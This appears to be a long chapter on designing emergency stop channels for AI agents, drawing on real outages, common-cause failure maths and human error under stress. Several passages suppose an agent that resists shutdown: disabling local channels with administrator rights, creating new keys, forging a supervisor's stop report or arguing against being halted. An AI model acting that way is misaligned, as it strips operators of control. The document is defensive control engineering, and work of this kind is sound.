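On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about seven hours. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the company's backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. A bug in Facebook's tool for blocking dangerous commands let this one through.

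A safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into machines' numerical addresses, stop announcing themselves to the internet when they lose contact with the data centres. That makes sense when one location has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But the whole backbone was down, so the servers at every location stopped announcing themselves at once, and nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

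The engineers could not reach the data centres in the usual way, and the loss of name lookup broke many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook's out-of-band network, which existed for such emergencies, was also down, and the company does not explain why. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that the outage locked employees out of their offices and disabled a security login that ran on Facebook itself.

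Facebook had to send people to the data centres. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* cites news reports that engineers could not get in. Facebook says only that entry took extra time because the buildings are hard to get into, and that the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Once the backbone was working, engineers restored services gradually, because power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. Drills had prepared them for this, but none had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

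Facebook considers slower recovery an acceptable trade-off for better everyday security. The security consultant Fred Cohen, quoted by Communications of the ACM, blames the design: "No single act should have this level of consequence." A halt channel can avoid some of this trade-off because stopping a machine requires less control over it than repairing it. A switch that can only turn the agent off can safely be easier to reach than the controls that change its settings.

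### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, carried its mobile, home internet and business traffic over one core network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator, describes how that network failed on 8 July 2022. At 4:43 a.m., staff tidying up router settings deleted a filter. Routing data flooded the core routers, which had no overload limit and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers did not fully restore it until the next morning.

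The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the upgrade high-risk at the start, but its risk formula factored in earlier successes and had lowered the rating to "low" by the sixth phase. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory first.

The network that engineers used to manage the routers ran over the same core, so they lost remote access to the equipment they needed to fix. They also lost contact with one another, because most of them used Rogers for their phones and home internet. Staff took more than two hours to reach the company's network operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending rival operators' SIM cards to its remote sites so people there could make calls.

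Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. At first they could not read the failed routers' error logs, and Rogers had made several changes that night, any of which might have been responsible. They focused first on the core routers, which had crashed, and then on the routers that had flooded them.

Many Rogers customers also could not call 911. A phone normally switches to another company's network for an emergency call if it can't find its own. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed on a network that could not connect the call. A backup that starts only when the main system fails completely may not start during a partial failure.

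Rogers's emergency drills before the outage had not revealed that phones and backup links were missing. The company has since built a separate management network, connected key sites through other providers and given its incident teams backup phones.

### Mapping the dependencies

Some of these links would have been visible on paper. The builder of a halt channel can look for them as follows:

1. List every channel, including informal ones such as pulling a plug or phoning a supplier.
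2. For each channel, write down what it needs under eight headings: power, network, name lookup, login service, cloud account, software, building access and people. Include whatever the confirmation needs, since it may travel by a different route from the stop command.
3. Ask what each of those things needs in turn. The Rogers engineers had phones, but the phones needed the Rogers network.
4. Mark an item "A" if the agent also uses it or can change it, and "C" if another channel uses it.
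5. For each marked item, ask whether the agent would stop if the item failed. If it would, the sharing does little harm. If the agent would keep running, replace the item, add an alternative from another supplier, or make its loss trigger a stop.
6. Ask whether the agent could disable or alter the item on purpose. If so, move the item out of the agent's reach.

Step 3 often reveals dependencies in unexpected places. During the outage in Northern Virginia in October 2025, customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service from AWS, could not run queries with their usual credentials in any region of the world, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups through Northern Virginia. People who used a root credential, the most powerful login an account has, also got errors when they tried to reach the management website in other regions. An AWS status notice, quoted by Sayer in Network World,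 listed permission updates among the global features that relied on Northern Virginia. A company with all its servers in Ireland could therefore have had trouble stopping an agent running on them.

As an example of the whole procedure, suppose a company rents a cloud server for an office agent that reads mail, updates customer records and pays invoices. The first design has three halt channels, and one engineer operates all of them from the office.

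| Need | Stop file | Credential revocation | Firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Cloud data centre (A, C) | Login provider's data centre (A, C) | Cloud data centre (A, C) |
| Network | Office internet line (C) | Office internet line (C) | Office internet line (C) |
| Name lookup | Company DNS (A, C) | Company DNS (A, C) | Company DNS (A, C) |
| Login service | Company login (A, C) | Company login (A, C) | Company login (A, C) |
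| Cloud account | Main account (A, C) | None | Main account (A, C) |
| Software | Supervisor on the agent's server (A) | Login provider's admin website | Cloud provider's control plane |
| Building access | Office door system (C) | Office door system (C) | Office door system (C) |
| People | One engineer (C) | One engineer (C) | One engineer (C) |

Sharing the cloud data centre's power does little harm, because a power failure there stops the agent too. Sharing the company login is a serious problem, because an agent that already holds a valid token can keep working after the login service fails. A DNS failure may have the same effect if the agent already has connections open. Sharing the office line, the door system or the engineer is worse still, because the agent doesn't need them. Apart from the power failure, any of these failures could disable all three channels while the agent keeps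 paying invoices.

### Six channels under six conditions

The table below compares the channels from the last three sections. Its entries apply when a supervisor checks the stop file, a relay carries all the agent's traffic, and a licence covers a day's work on the chips that run the agent's model. Chip licences are still only a proposal, so their row describes the design.

| Channel | Network down | Login service down | Power down | Host compromised | Agent interfering | Operator off site |
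|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop file | On site only | Yes, with a local login | Yes | No | Yes, if permissions are right | With a remote login |
| Credential revocation | When tokens expire | When tokens expire | Yes | Known credentials only | Partly | Yes |
| Network cut | With a separate link to the relay | With a separate login | Yes | Outside harm only | Partly | Yes |
| Interlock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless a sensor triggers it |
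| Power cutoff | By hand or separate link | By hand or separate login | Only if it includes batteries | Yes | Yes | With a remote switch |
| Chip licence | Slowly | Slowly | Yes | Probably | Probably | Slowly |

**When the network is down**, the operator loses contact with the agent's site, but the agent can still act on local files or through another connection. Someone at the machine can create a stop file, press an interlock's button or unplug it. A remote operator needs a separate link, such as a mobile connection, to reach the relay or a power switch. A revocation order may not get through, but short-lived tokens and chip licences expire anyway.

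When the company's login service is down, an interlock is unaffected because it needs no login. The stop file, the relay and the power switch need only accounts stored on the devices themselves, but companies often lose this advantage by connecting such devices to the central login for convenience. Revocation is affected most, because the operator can't order it and services that check tokens offline keep accepting them. A chip's licence still runs out.

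When the power fails, the danger is that the agent's server keeps running on batteries or restarts when power returns. A stop file survives a restart, but it works only if the supervisor starts before the agent. Revocation happens on other machines, so it doesn't depend on the server's power. A relay carries no traffic without power, and the builder can set it to stay off when power returns. An interlock's contactors open and stay open until they are reset. A power cutoff must also disconnect the batteries, and a licensed chip would need a new licence after losing power.

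**Host compromised.** An intruder with administrator rights can delete the stop file and kill the supervisor. The other channels act from outside the machine, but revocation misses credentials that the operator doesn't know about, and a network cut leaves the intruder free to damage local files. An interlock or a power cutoff works if the intruder can't reach its controls. In the Triton attack, the intruders could reach the safety controller. The licensing circuits should resist a compromised operating system, but nobody has built a prototype to test.

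**Agent interfering.** Here the agent lacks administrator rights but tries to keep working. Correct permissions protect the stop file. Revoking credentials and cutting network access are only partly effective, because the agent may have created new keys or started jobs on other machines. The agent cannot close an open contactor, although it could persuade a person to do so. A chip licence should also work, unless the agent can switch to a model on unlicensed chips.

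Revocation and the relay work best when the operator is off site. A stop file needs a remote login, and a power cutoff needs a remotely controlled switch. An interlock needs someone beside the machine, or a sensor that opens the circuit automatically. The licensing authority can refuse a renewal from anywhere, but the operator has to persuade it first.

No channel works in every situation, so the builder should combine channels that don't fail in the same ones. An interlock and a relay complement each other well, because a person beside the machine can use the interlock and a remote operator can use the relay. Revocation and a firewall rule are a poor pair if both depend on the same login, because an operator who can't log in can't use either.

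| Channel | Speed | Precision | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop file | About 11 seconds, including cleanup | One agent | Little |
| Credential revocation | Seconds to a day | One agent, if it has its own role | Locks out anyone who shares the credentials |
| Network cut | Seconds | One agent, if it has its own relay | May block logs and cleanup |
| Interlock | Usually under a second | One machine or work area | May damage goods or interrupt other work |
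| Power cutoff | Seconds, plus any travel time | One server to a whole room | Loses unsaved data and may stop other customers' work |
| Chip licence | A day or more | Every job on the chip | Stops harmless work too |

The speeds are measured from the decision to stop. An interlock is fast because it only has to open a circuit, whereas revocation takes effect only once many servers update or tokens expire. Precision depends mostly on preparation, because an operator can't separate shared credentials in the middle of an emergency. The channels that are hardest for a hostile agent to defeat also tend to do the most collateral damage, which is a reason to hold some of them in reserve.

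### How much a second channel adds

Suppose a channel fails once in 100 attempts. If a second channel is equally reliable and fails for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01). Shared causes of failure make joint failures much more common than that.

Safety engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It divides each channel's failures into those that are its own and those that come from a shared cause and disable every channel at once. The Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then approximately:

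chance that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 10%, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each channel fails on its own with probability 0.009, so the probability that both do so together is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total probability that both channels fail is about 0.00108, or once in 925 attempts. This is nearly 11 times the probability for independent channels, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

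Adding a third channel with the same shared cause of failure barely helps, because it reduces only the chance that all the channels fail independently, which was already tiny. The chance that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 999 attempts.

| Arrangement | All channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| One channel | 100 attempts |
| Two channels, 10% shared | 925 |
| Three channels, the same 10% shared | 999 |
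| Two channels, 5% shared | 1,694 |
| Two independent channels | 10,000 |
| Two channels, 10% shared, plus an independent third | 92,500 |

Halving the shared fraction helps much more than adding a third channel of the same kind. Adding a third channel that shares nothing with the others helps even more. So for the office agent, giving one existing channel its own login would probably help more than adding a fourth channel that uses the company login.

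The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. In practice, a cause might disable only two of three channels, and the third would then be worth more than the model implies.

Redundant copies can also cause a failure that a single copy would not. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's network addresses, each in a separate group of data centres so that one could fail without affecting the others. In October 2025, one copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that set, leaving DynamoDB with no address. Two halt channels can interfere with each other in a similar way if, for example, one restarts a machine that the other is meant to keep off.

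### Estimating the shared fraction

Builders can estimate β with a checklist or from records of past failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) describes the checklist's 37 questions, which cover eight kinds of defence against common-cause failures. Each answer earns a score, and the total determines β.

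Records suggest that engineers have tended to underestimate β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, looking for dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed and that surfaced only when someone tested the equipment or needed it. They recommend a β of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

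For emergency shutdown valves, the recommended figure rose from 5% to 12%. In the two-channel example, that change makes both channels fail once in 783 attempts instead of once in 1,694. Hauge and colleagues recommend 20% for fire dampers, which would make both fail once in 484 attempts.

These figures don't transfer directly to agents. The study compared similar components, such as one valve with another, while a stop file and a power switch have much less in common. But halt channels may all depend on one company login, which the valves did not. The fraction also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. A builder without records should try several values, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and check that the design is good enough at the highest. The failure rate *p* is also uncertain, partly because it depends on how often someone tests the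 channel.

The alarm that triggers the channels can be their largest shared cause of failure. Perez cites a study in which a monitor detected 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is a good result, but if every channel depends on that monitor, the other 5.3% of violations lead to no halt. Adding more ways to stop the agent can't lower that miss rate, but adding a second way to detect trouble, such as a bank's own fraud checks, can.

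The beta-factor model works worst when the agent adapts. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable agent can work out how its controls operate and act against them. Defeating one channel makes the agent more likely to defeat a similar one, and its attempts come exactly when the operator needs the channels.

Suppose that in 1% of emergencies the agent has gained administrator rights and disables every channel on its own machine. Two local channels that would otherwise fail together once in 925 attempts now fail together about once in 90, and adding a dozen more on the same machine would barely help. Adding a relay outside the machine that independently fails once in 100 attempts reduces the combined failure rate to about once in 9,000. The 1% is a guess, and counting past failures can't give a reliable estimate because a more capable model may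 find a weakness that earlier ones missed. Against such an agent, the builder should rely less on the calculated odds and more on whether at least one channel is entirely out of its reach.

### The order in which channels fire

Channels that work well separately can obstruct each other. Cutting the power first destroys the evidence that freezing the program would have saved, and revoking credentials first can prevent the program from finishing a half-completed change. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that specifies the order of steps in a stop. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident.

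The order in which to try the channels depends on what is wrong. For an ordinary fault, operators can start with the gentlest channel that is fast enough. If they distrust the agent or its machine, they should start with a channel outside the machine, because asking a hostile agent to finish up and stop would give it time to react.

Each channel should have a deadline. If no confirmation arrives by then, the next channel should start automatically, without waiting for a report that the earlier one has failed. Waiting is dangerous because a channel can appear to work when it doesn't, as happened with the Rogers phones that could not call 911.

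### A cloud office agent

The first design for the office agent had five shared weaknesses that could leave the agent running. The company can remove most of them without adding a fourth channel:

- A relay at a second cloud provider replaces the firewall rule. It has its own login, and the emergency instructions give its numerical address in case name lookup fails.
- The supervisor accepts a stop command from an emergency account stored on the server, as well as from the company login.
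- Two engineers are on call, with phones on different mobile networks, and both keep what they need to log in at home.
- The agent's tokens last 5 minutes, and the bank pays out no more than $10,000 an hour from the account.

The channels still share the same engineers and alarm, so the relay also closes automatically if the company's monitoring system, which runs outside the main cloud account, has not contacted it for 60 seconds. This will sometimes stop a healthy agent during an outage, but for payments that costs less than letting a faulty agent keep running.

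Suppose the agent makes 30 wrongful payments a minute, as in the earlier examples, and each is worth $200. One command from an engineer starts the following sequence.

| Step | Ordinary fault | Agent or server under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once, the relay blocks payments but lets other changes finish. The supervisor turns off restarts and scheduled jobs and asks the program to stop. | At once, the relay blocks all the agent's traffic except log entries. |
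| 2 | After 10 seconds, the supervisor kills whatever remains and reports the result. | At the same time, the login service revokes the agent's credentials, in case some work without the relay. |
| 3 | After 15 seconds without confirmation, the relay blocks everything except log entries. | The supervisor freezes the program and turns off restarts. |
| 4 | The login service revokes the agent's credentials. | The engineer saves a copy of the server, then shuts it down through the cloud provider. |
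| 5 | The engineer checks the bank's records for new payments. | The engineer phones the bank and checks its records. |

If the relay works, only payments already under way go through. If it fails during an ordinary fault, the supervisor stops the agent within about 11 seconds, after five or six more payments. If both fail, a bank that checks tokens offline could accept payments for almost 5 minutes after the revocation. At this rate the agent would reach the $10,000 cap before those 5 minutes were up, so the cap would limit the loss.

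If the engineer suspects an intrusion, they should not rely on the supervisor's report that the program is frozen, because an intruder could forge it. The records at the bank and the relay are better evidence. The cloud provider's shutdown command depends on a control plane that may be unavailable, so it comes after the steps in the sequence that stop the payments.

### A warehouse robot

For a robot that works near people, the physical stop comes first. Suppose an agent on a warehouse server directs wheeled robots that carry shelves at 1.5 metres a second. If a robot waited for three missed heartbeats 10 seconds apart, it would travel 45 metres before it began to brake. With heartbeats every tenth of a second it would travel 45 centimetres, but even that is too far if someone is directly in front of it. Each robot therefore needs its own scanner and red button, both wired to a safety controller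 that works without the agent or the network.

The dependency map leads to different conclusions for warehouse robots. The safety controller and the motors share a battery, which is acceptable if springs apply the brakes when the power fails. The agent's commands and the remote stop signal share the warehouse's wireless network, which is also acceptable if a robot stops when it loses contact. But a network outage would then stop every robot at once, and some might block a fire exit. The routing rules should prevent a robot from entering an exit lane unless it has room to leave, and staff need a way to release the brakes and push a robot aside.

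When a robot endangers someone, the channels fire in this order:

1. The scanner or the button makes the safety controller brake the robot and then remove motor power, as in a category 1 stop. If the controller detects a fault in itself, it removes power immediately and the springs apply the brakes.
2. The safety controller's signal also makes the warehouse system hold nearby robots and reject new tasks for that area. Without this step, the agent might send another robot to finish the job.
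3. If the agent may have caused the danger, its supervisor turns off restarts and ends the program. Otherwise the agent could send the robot back to the same place once someone resets the button.
4. The login service revokes the agent's access to the warehouse system, in case a sub-agent or a queued job is still issuing orders.
5. If the robot is still moving, a trained person disconnects its battery with a switch on the outside, provided they can reach it safely.

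Steps 1 and 2 should take less than a second and need no decision from the agent's operator. Step 5 does not have to wait for steps 3 and 4, which deal with software that may be working normally.

If the agent is only sending parcels to the wrong shelves, the order changes. The supervisor stops the agent first, then the robots finish their current moves and park, and the motors lose power last. Braking every robot where it stands would leave loaded shelves in the aisles and make the cleanup harder. The scanners and buttons stay active throughout, because a parking robot can still hit someone.

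## Designing the control for a person under stress

The office agent's stop sequence starts with one command from an engineer, and the engineer may not give it. In the earlier example, two channels that share 10% of their failures fail together about once in 925 attempts. If the engineer fails to start either channel in 5% of emergencies, the agent keeps running in about one emergency in 20. A third channel would barely reduce that rate, but a control that people reliably use would reduce it a great deal.

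### What people do in the first minutes

*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that case studies and reviews find panic rare, although emergency planners have often assumed that people in danger panic. Survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly help one another. Exceptions include evacuations in which people looked after only themselves. Disaster researchers call the planners' assumption a myth, partly because observers tend to label behaviour as panic afterwards, using information that the survivors did not have. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reaches the same conclusion from more than 50 years of research.

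Belief in the myth of mass panic can do harm. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* gives the example of responders who expect panic in an event hall and therefore withhold a clear fire warning. A builder who expects users to panic may make a similar mistake by hiding the stop button or surrounding it with warnings.

Freezing, delay and missed steps are more realistic worries. *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency* (Leach, 2005) proposes that people freeze because an emergency leaves too little time for the supervisory attentional system, which chooses a response when habit does not supply one. Leach and Louise Ansell tested 14 Royal Air Force crew during a two-week survival exercise and found that stress impaired their control of attention (Jarrett, 2008, *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies*). The sample was small and the emergency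 simulated, but the finding fits a pattern in real accidents, where air passengers inflate their life jackets too early.

People can also do most of a task and leave out a vital step. The Psychologist cites a 1991 study of people under threat of attack, some of whom suffocated in gas masks because they had not opened the filters. The article links such errors to working memory, whose capacity shrinks under anxiety, time pressure and unfamiliar events. A loud alarm can also startle people, briefly interrupting whatever they are doing. A stop control should therefore not require anyone to remember a sequence of steps in the first few seconds.

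### Why riders left the stop button alone

The escalator's stop button at Davis station needed one press and no login, yet nobody used it while Steven McCluskey was trapped for more than twenty minutes. About 12 people passed him, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez adds that they were on the parallel staircase and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Two riders were evidently willing to help, but they pulled at him instead of pressing the button.

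Such inaction is unusual. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a conflict is hard to miss, and a man lying at the bottom of an escalator at five in the morning may look drunk or asleep.

Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that when the same escalator caught a woman's clothing on 31 July, a fellow rider pressed the button. The transit authority's publicity campaign may have helped, but the circumstances also differed. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider was just ahead of her, and so was close to both the accident and the control.

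Riders have used the buttons elsewhere too. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an accident in June in which passers-by stopped an escalator and the trapped person escaped injury. The Davis footage had been in the news for weeks by then, but a passenger also found the button amid the screaming in an earlier accident at Boston's Back Bay station, where an escalator ran backwards and injured nine people (CBS News, *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*). Obvious danger may prompt people as effectively as a campaign does. An agent that quietly sends the wrong payments creates no obvious danger, so its builder has to supply the prompt.

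Even staff need time to respond to an emergency. At a Washington station, a manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a passenger fell, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). That time included noticing the fall, deciding to act and reaching the control. The 30-second decision in the harm budget is therefore optimistic unless the engineer is already watching. In 57 seconds, the payment agent from the earlier examples would make 28 wrongful payments totaling $5,600.

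### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

Trained professionals also fail to use stops even when rules require it. In a go-around, pilots abandon a landing and climb away to try again. Airlines require one when an approach is unstable at a set altitude, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, which make up 3.5% to 4% of all approaches.

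The report estimates that going around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents, although Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the studies behind this figure are somewhat subjective. Not all of the other 97% of decisions were bad, because most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing and going around has its own risks. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

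To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 of them online, asking each to recall a recent unstable approach or go-around. If a pilot had experienced both, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about. This made the two groups more comparable, though the answers still depended on memory. The pilots generally did not think the official criteria were realistic, and they underestimated the danger of continuing.

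The pilots' managers seemed largely unconcerned. Only 164 of the 880 visits to a separate survey for managers produced a completed form (19%), compared with 34% for the pilots' survey, which was longer. The researchers interpreted the gap as a sign of disengagement, which is plausible, but busy people ignore surveys for many reasons.

Blajev and Curtis recommend revising the criteria so that they make sense to crews, and following up every unstable landing without punishing anyone. They also suggest that automatic alerts could improve decisions more than any other measure, because an alert relieves the pilot of some of the burden of judgement.

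If the instructions for an agent's stop control tell staff to halt the agent whenever it makes more than ten payments a minute, and it often does so legitimately, staff will learn to ignore the instruction. Managers should ask about alarms that did not lead to a stop. Otherwise they will hear about ignored alarms only when one turns out to have mattered.

### Acting quickly and making things worse

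On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of faulty trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's account.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so customer orders carrying the flag reactivated it. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

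Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, so they had to remember that this account's limit was $2 million. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

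Knight's technology team then tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This exposed the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew. The order does not record how the staff felt, so stress is only a likely explanation. A calm engineer might also have tried undoing the latest change, which is a standard repair. But the team could have diagnosed the fault safely after disconnecting the system from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

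A control may also work differently in an emergency than in everyday use, as some keyless car ignitions have. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego after the accelerator of a borrowed Lexus stuck. The car had a start button instead of a key. A brief press switched off the engine when the car was parked. When it was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for three seconds, long enough for a car at 100 miles an hour to travel about 130 metres.

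The delay guarded against accidental presses, which could also cause a crash on a motorway. No one knows whether the Lexus driver tried the button, but a driver who had only ever tapped it could easily conclude after a few taps that it did not work. In 2011, the US road-safety regulator proposed that a half-second press should be enough.

### Estimating the chance of error

Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate how likely such errors are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published two of the best-known methods, THERP in 1983 and SPAR-H in 2005. SPAR-H separates diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) from action (doing it). The analyst starts with a basic error probability for each and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as available time and stress.

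| Conditions | Error in diagnosis | Error in action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 0.1% |
| High stress (×2) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Extreme stress (×5) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Extreme stress and barely enough time (×5 × 10) | 50% | 5% |

A poorly laid out control raises the 5% failure rate in the last row to about 33%, after a correction that SPAR-H applies when three or more conditions are bad. According to these figures, a builder gains most by removing the need for diagnosis. Someone who has to identify the fault before stopping the agent will fail about half the time, compared with about once in 20 for someone who only has to press a clear button.

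THERP estimates the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an unusual event at close to 100% one minute after the alarm, 10% after ten minutes and 1% after twenty. At $6,000 a minute, the payment agent would do $60,000 of damage in the first ten minutes.

Neither method can predict how often an office worker will fail to stop an agent, because both describe trained crews in nuclear control rooms, where designers have spent years arranging the alarms. THERP's figures come largely from expert judgement and predate modern digital displays. Analysts who apply the same method to the same task can also reach quite different results. The numbers are more useful for comparing two designs of a control than for estimating how reliable either one is.

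### Seven rules for the control

The evidence supports seven design rules, but most of it comes from machines that people can see, and some of the rules are harder to apply to software.

| Rule | Main evidence | Difficulty with a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| One action | People suffocated because they missed a step in using a gas mask | The agent may be running in several places |
| Same gesture in calm and crisis | A tap stopped the Lexus's engine only when the car was parked | People reach the agent through chat, apps and consoles |
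| Visible location | Riders at Davis station passed the button | The agent has no obvious place to put a button |
| Immediate feedback | Knight's screen lagged and showed no limits | A stopped agent can look the same as a working one |
| No login that may be down | Facebook's outage disabled its own login | Strangers may be able to reach an open control |
| Short written procedure | Knight had no guidance on disconnecting | Agents fail in more varied ways than machines do |
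| Protection against accidental presses | Washington's transit authority feared that pranksters would make riders fall | A mistaken stop may leave work half done |

Perez notes that ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machines, calls for "a single human action" that overrides all other functions. For the office agent, one press has to reach the relay, the supervisor and the login service. The earlier design does this, but it has separate sequences for an ordinary fault and a suspected intrusion. To choose between them, the engineer has to diagnose the problem, which SPAR-H suggests people do badly under pressure.

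The builder can design the button so that nobody has to choose a shutdown sequence before pressing it. The button starts the gentler sequence, the one for an ordinary fault. After 15 seconds, the relay cuts off everything except logs and cleanup software, even if the supervisor reports that the agent has stopped. The cut does little harm if the report is true and limits the damage if an intruder forged it. An engineer who already suspects an intrusion can still cut everything off immediately.

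Staff should also use the emergency button for routine pauses, such as before maintenance, so that pressing it becomes a habit. Summer Yue typed to her agent in an emergency because that was how she always gave it instructions. If people normally control an agent by chat, the program should treat any message that might mean "stop" as a halt command. Pressing the button again must never restart the agent, because a frightened person may press it several times.

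**Visible location.** The control should be wherever people are likely to notice trouble first. An escalator's stop button is beside the escalator, but an agent's harm may appear in a bank statement, a customer's complaint or an alert on a phone. The office agent should have a button in every alert, beside the chat box and on the home screens of the engineers' phones. A desktop computer that runs an agent could have a label showing which plug to pull.

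The display also has to make the danger visible. An engineer learns more from a counter that reads "31 payments this minute, limit 10" than from a list of 31 payments, because the counter includes the limit. Knight's staff had to remember the limit, and memory is unreliable under stress.

**Immediate feedback.** The control should acknowledge a press within about a second and then report what has stopped, for example "Relay closed at 18:04:12. No payments since. Waiting for the login service." It should get this information from the relay and the bank, not from the agent. Someone who presses an escalator's stop button sees and hears it stop, but an agent gives no such sign, and a person who sees no effect may try riskier measures, as Knight's team did.

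**The control should not depend on a login that may be down.** Perez describes a scenario in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account. A mechanical switch on the oven would solve the problem. For the office agent, a button on the office wall could close the relay through a mobile connection, without a login.

A stop button that can be reached over the internet needs some protection against strangers. Each engineer's phone can hold a permanent key that only allows it to stop the agent. The relay checks the key itself, so the button works even when the company's login service is down. A thief who unlocked the phone could not start the agent, change its settings or read its data. If the thief halted the agent for an hour, it would cost $3,000 at the earlier estimate of $50 a minute in late payments, the same as 30 seconds of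 wrongful payments.

**Short written procedure.** Instructions for an emergency should fit on a card, because people under stress have little attention to spare for a manual. They should also start with the stop, so that a reader who gets no further has done the most important part. A card for the payment agent might read:

1. If the payment counter is over its limit, or you see a payment you cannot explain, press STOP.
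2. Watch the relay's display. If payments are still going through after 15 seconds, phone the bank on the number below.
3. Phone the other engineer.
4. Do not reinstall, repair or restart anything until you have both looked at the records.

The last line is there because the attempted repair at Knight spread the fault. The card should also state who may press the button, so nobody loses time asking permission.

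Unlike an escalator, an agent may also try to explain itself. It might reply that the payments are legitimate, or that stopping now would corrupt the accounts. The explanation could be true, but Perez warns that an agent can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. Staff should therefore press the button first and read the explanation afterwards. The builder's choice of safe state will already have dealt with any real danger in stopping.

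The usual software safeguard against accidental presses is a second screen with the question "Are you sure?" If it delays a genuine stop by 5 seconds, it costs $500 in each real emergency, because the payment agent does $100 of damage a second. A mistaken stop that lasts 10 minutes also costs $500. The screen is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than one mistaken stop for every genuine one.

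With a second screen, someone may also press the button and turn away to phone the bank without seeing the question. If this happens in 2% of emergencies and the agent runs for three more minutes each time, it adds an average of $360 to the cost of each emergency. The screen would then be worthwhile only if it prevented about 1.7 mistaken stops for every genuine one. A second screen might be justified for an agent that routes emergency calls, because people could die if someone stops it by mistake.

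Physical guards usually take less time. A hinged cover or a recessed button prevents most accidental presses without making the user answer a prompt. On a phone, a short swipe does much the same, since a phone in a pocket is less likely to register a swipe than a tap.

Designers can also make mistaken stops less harmful. Perez notes that Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches so that riders did not fall. The office agent's gentler sequence similarly lets harmless changes finish before it ends the program. An accidental press then leaves the company with some late payments but no half-written customer records to repair.

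## Deciding who may stop the agent and when it stops automatically

An engineer with a clear stop button may still not press it if they think the decision belongs to someone else. So the builder has to decide in advance who may stop the agent and how sure they need to be before they do. Some agents do damage faster than anyone can decide to stop them, so the builder also has to choose which conditions stop the agent automatically.

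### Waiting for permission on Piper Alpha

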